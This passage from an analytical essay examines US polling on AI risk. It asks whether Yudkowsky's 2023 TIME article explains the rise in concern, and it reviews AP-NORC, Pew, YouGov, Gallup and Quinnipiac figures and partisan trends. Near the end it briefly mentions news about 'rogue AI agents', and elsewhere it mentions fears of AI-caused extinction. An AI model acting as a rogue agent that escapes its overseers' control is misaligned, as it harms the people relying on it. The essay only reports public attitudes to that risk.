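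In late September the AP-NORC Center, run jointly by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, polled 2,140 adults. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

This concern has not made AI a leading political issue. In a June 2026 poll by The Argument, a magazine, about a quarter of voters thought it likely that AI would cause extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs,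 relationships and mental health instead. Yudkowsky might reply that a campaign about jobs would lead to laws that protect jobs but do not prevent extinction.

### One article and a national trend

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since (Pew Research Center, 2026). Nearly all the change therefore happened in the eight months that included the Bankless interview and the TIME article.

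The same eight months included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement and most of the rise in newspaper coverage. Millions of people also tried ChatGPT. To isolate the article's effect, a researcher would need to know what people would have thought if they had never come across it. Pollsters did not ask who had read it. Even if they had, comparing readers with non-readers could mislead, because people who click on an article about shutting AI down are probably more worried than average to begin with.

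Even if the article changed the answer of half its readers, which is a very generous assumption, it would have needed to reach 28% of American adults, or about 73 million people, to move the national figure by 14 points. Some people heard the argument second-hand, through Fox News or a podcast, but short reports are unlikely to be more persuasive than the original.

Pew also asked about daily life rather than extinction, and answers to the best repeated question on extinction show no such jump. When YouGov asked that question again in November 2023, 43% were concerned, slightly fewer than in the week after the TIME article, even though people had by then had six months to hear about the extinction statement. No identical poll from before the article exists, so the article may have caused a rise that was already over by 3 April, but Monmouth's January result makes a large rise unlikely.

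Later polls point to other causes. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. An article from 2023 does not explain well why concern rose only among liberals, and a reaction to the Trump administration's support for the industry seems more likely. In Gallup (2026), the share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. That drop would be surprising if the warnings of 2023 had persuaded people permanently.

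By the autumn of 2026 Americans were also hearing the warning from people much more influential than Yudkowsky. Quinnipiac took its poll after news about rogue AI agents. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown.
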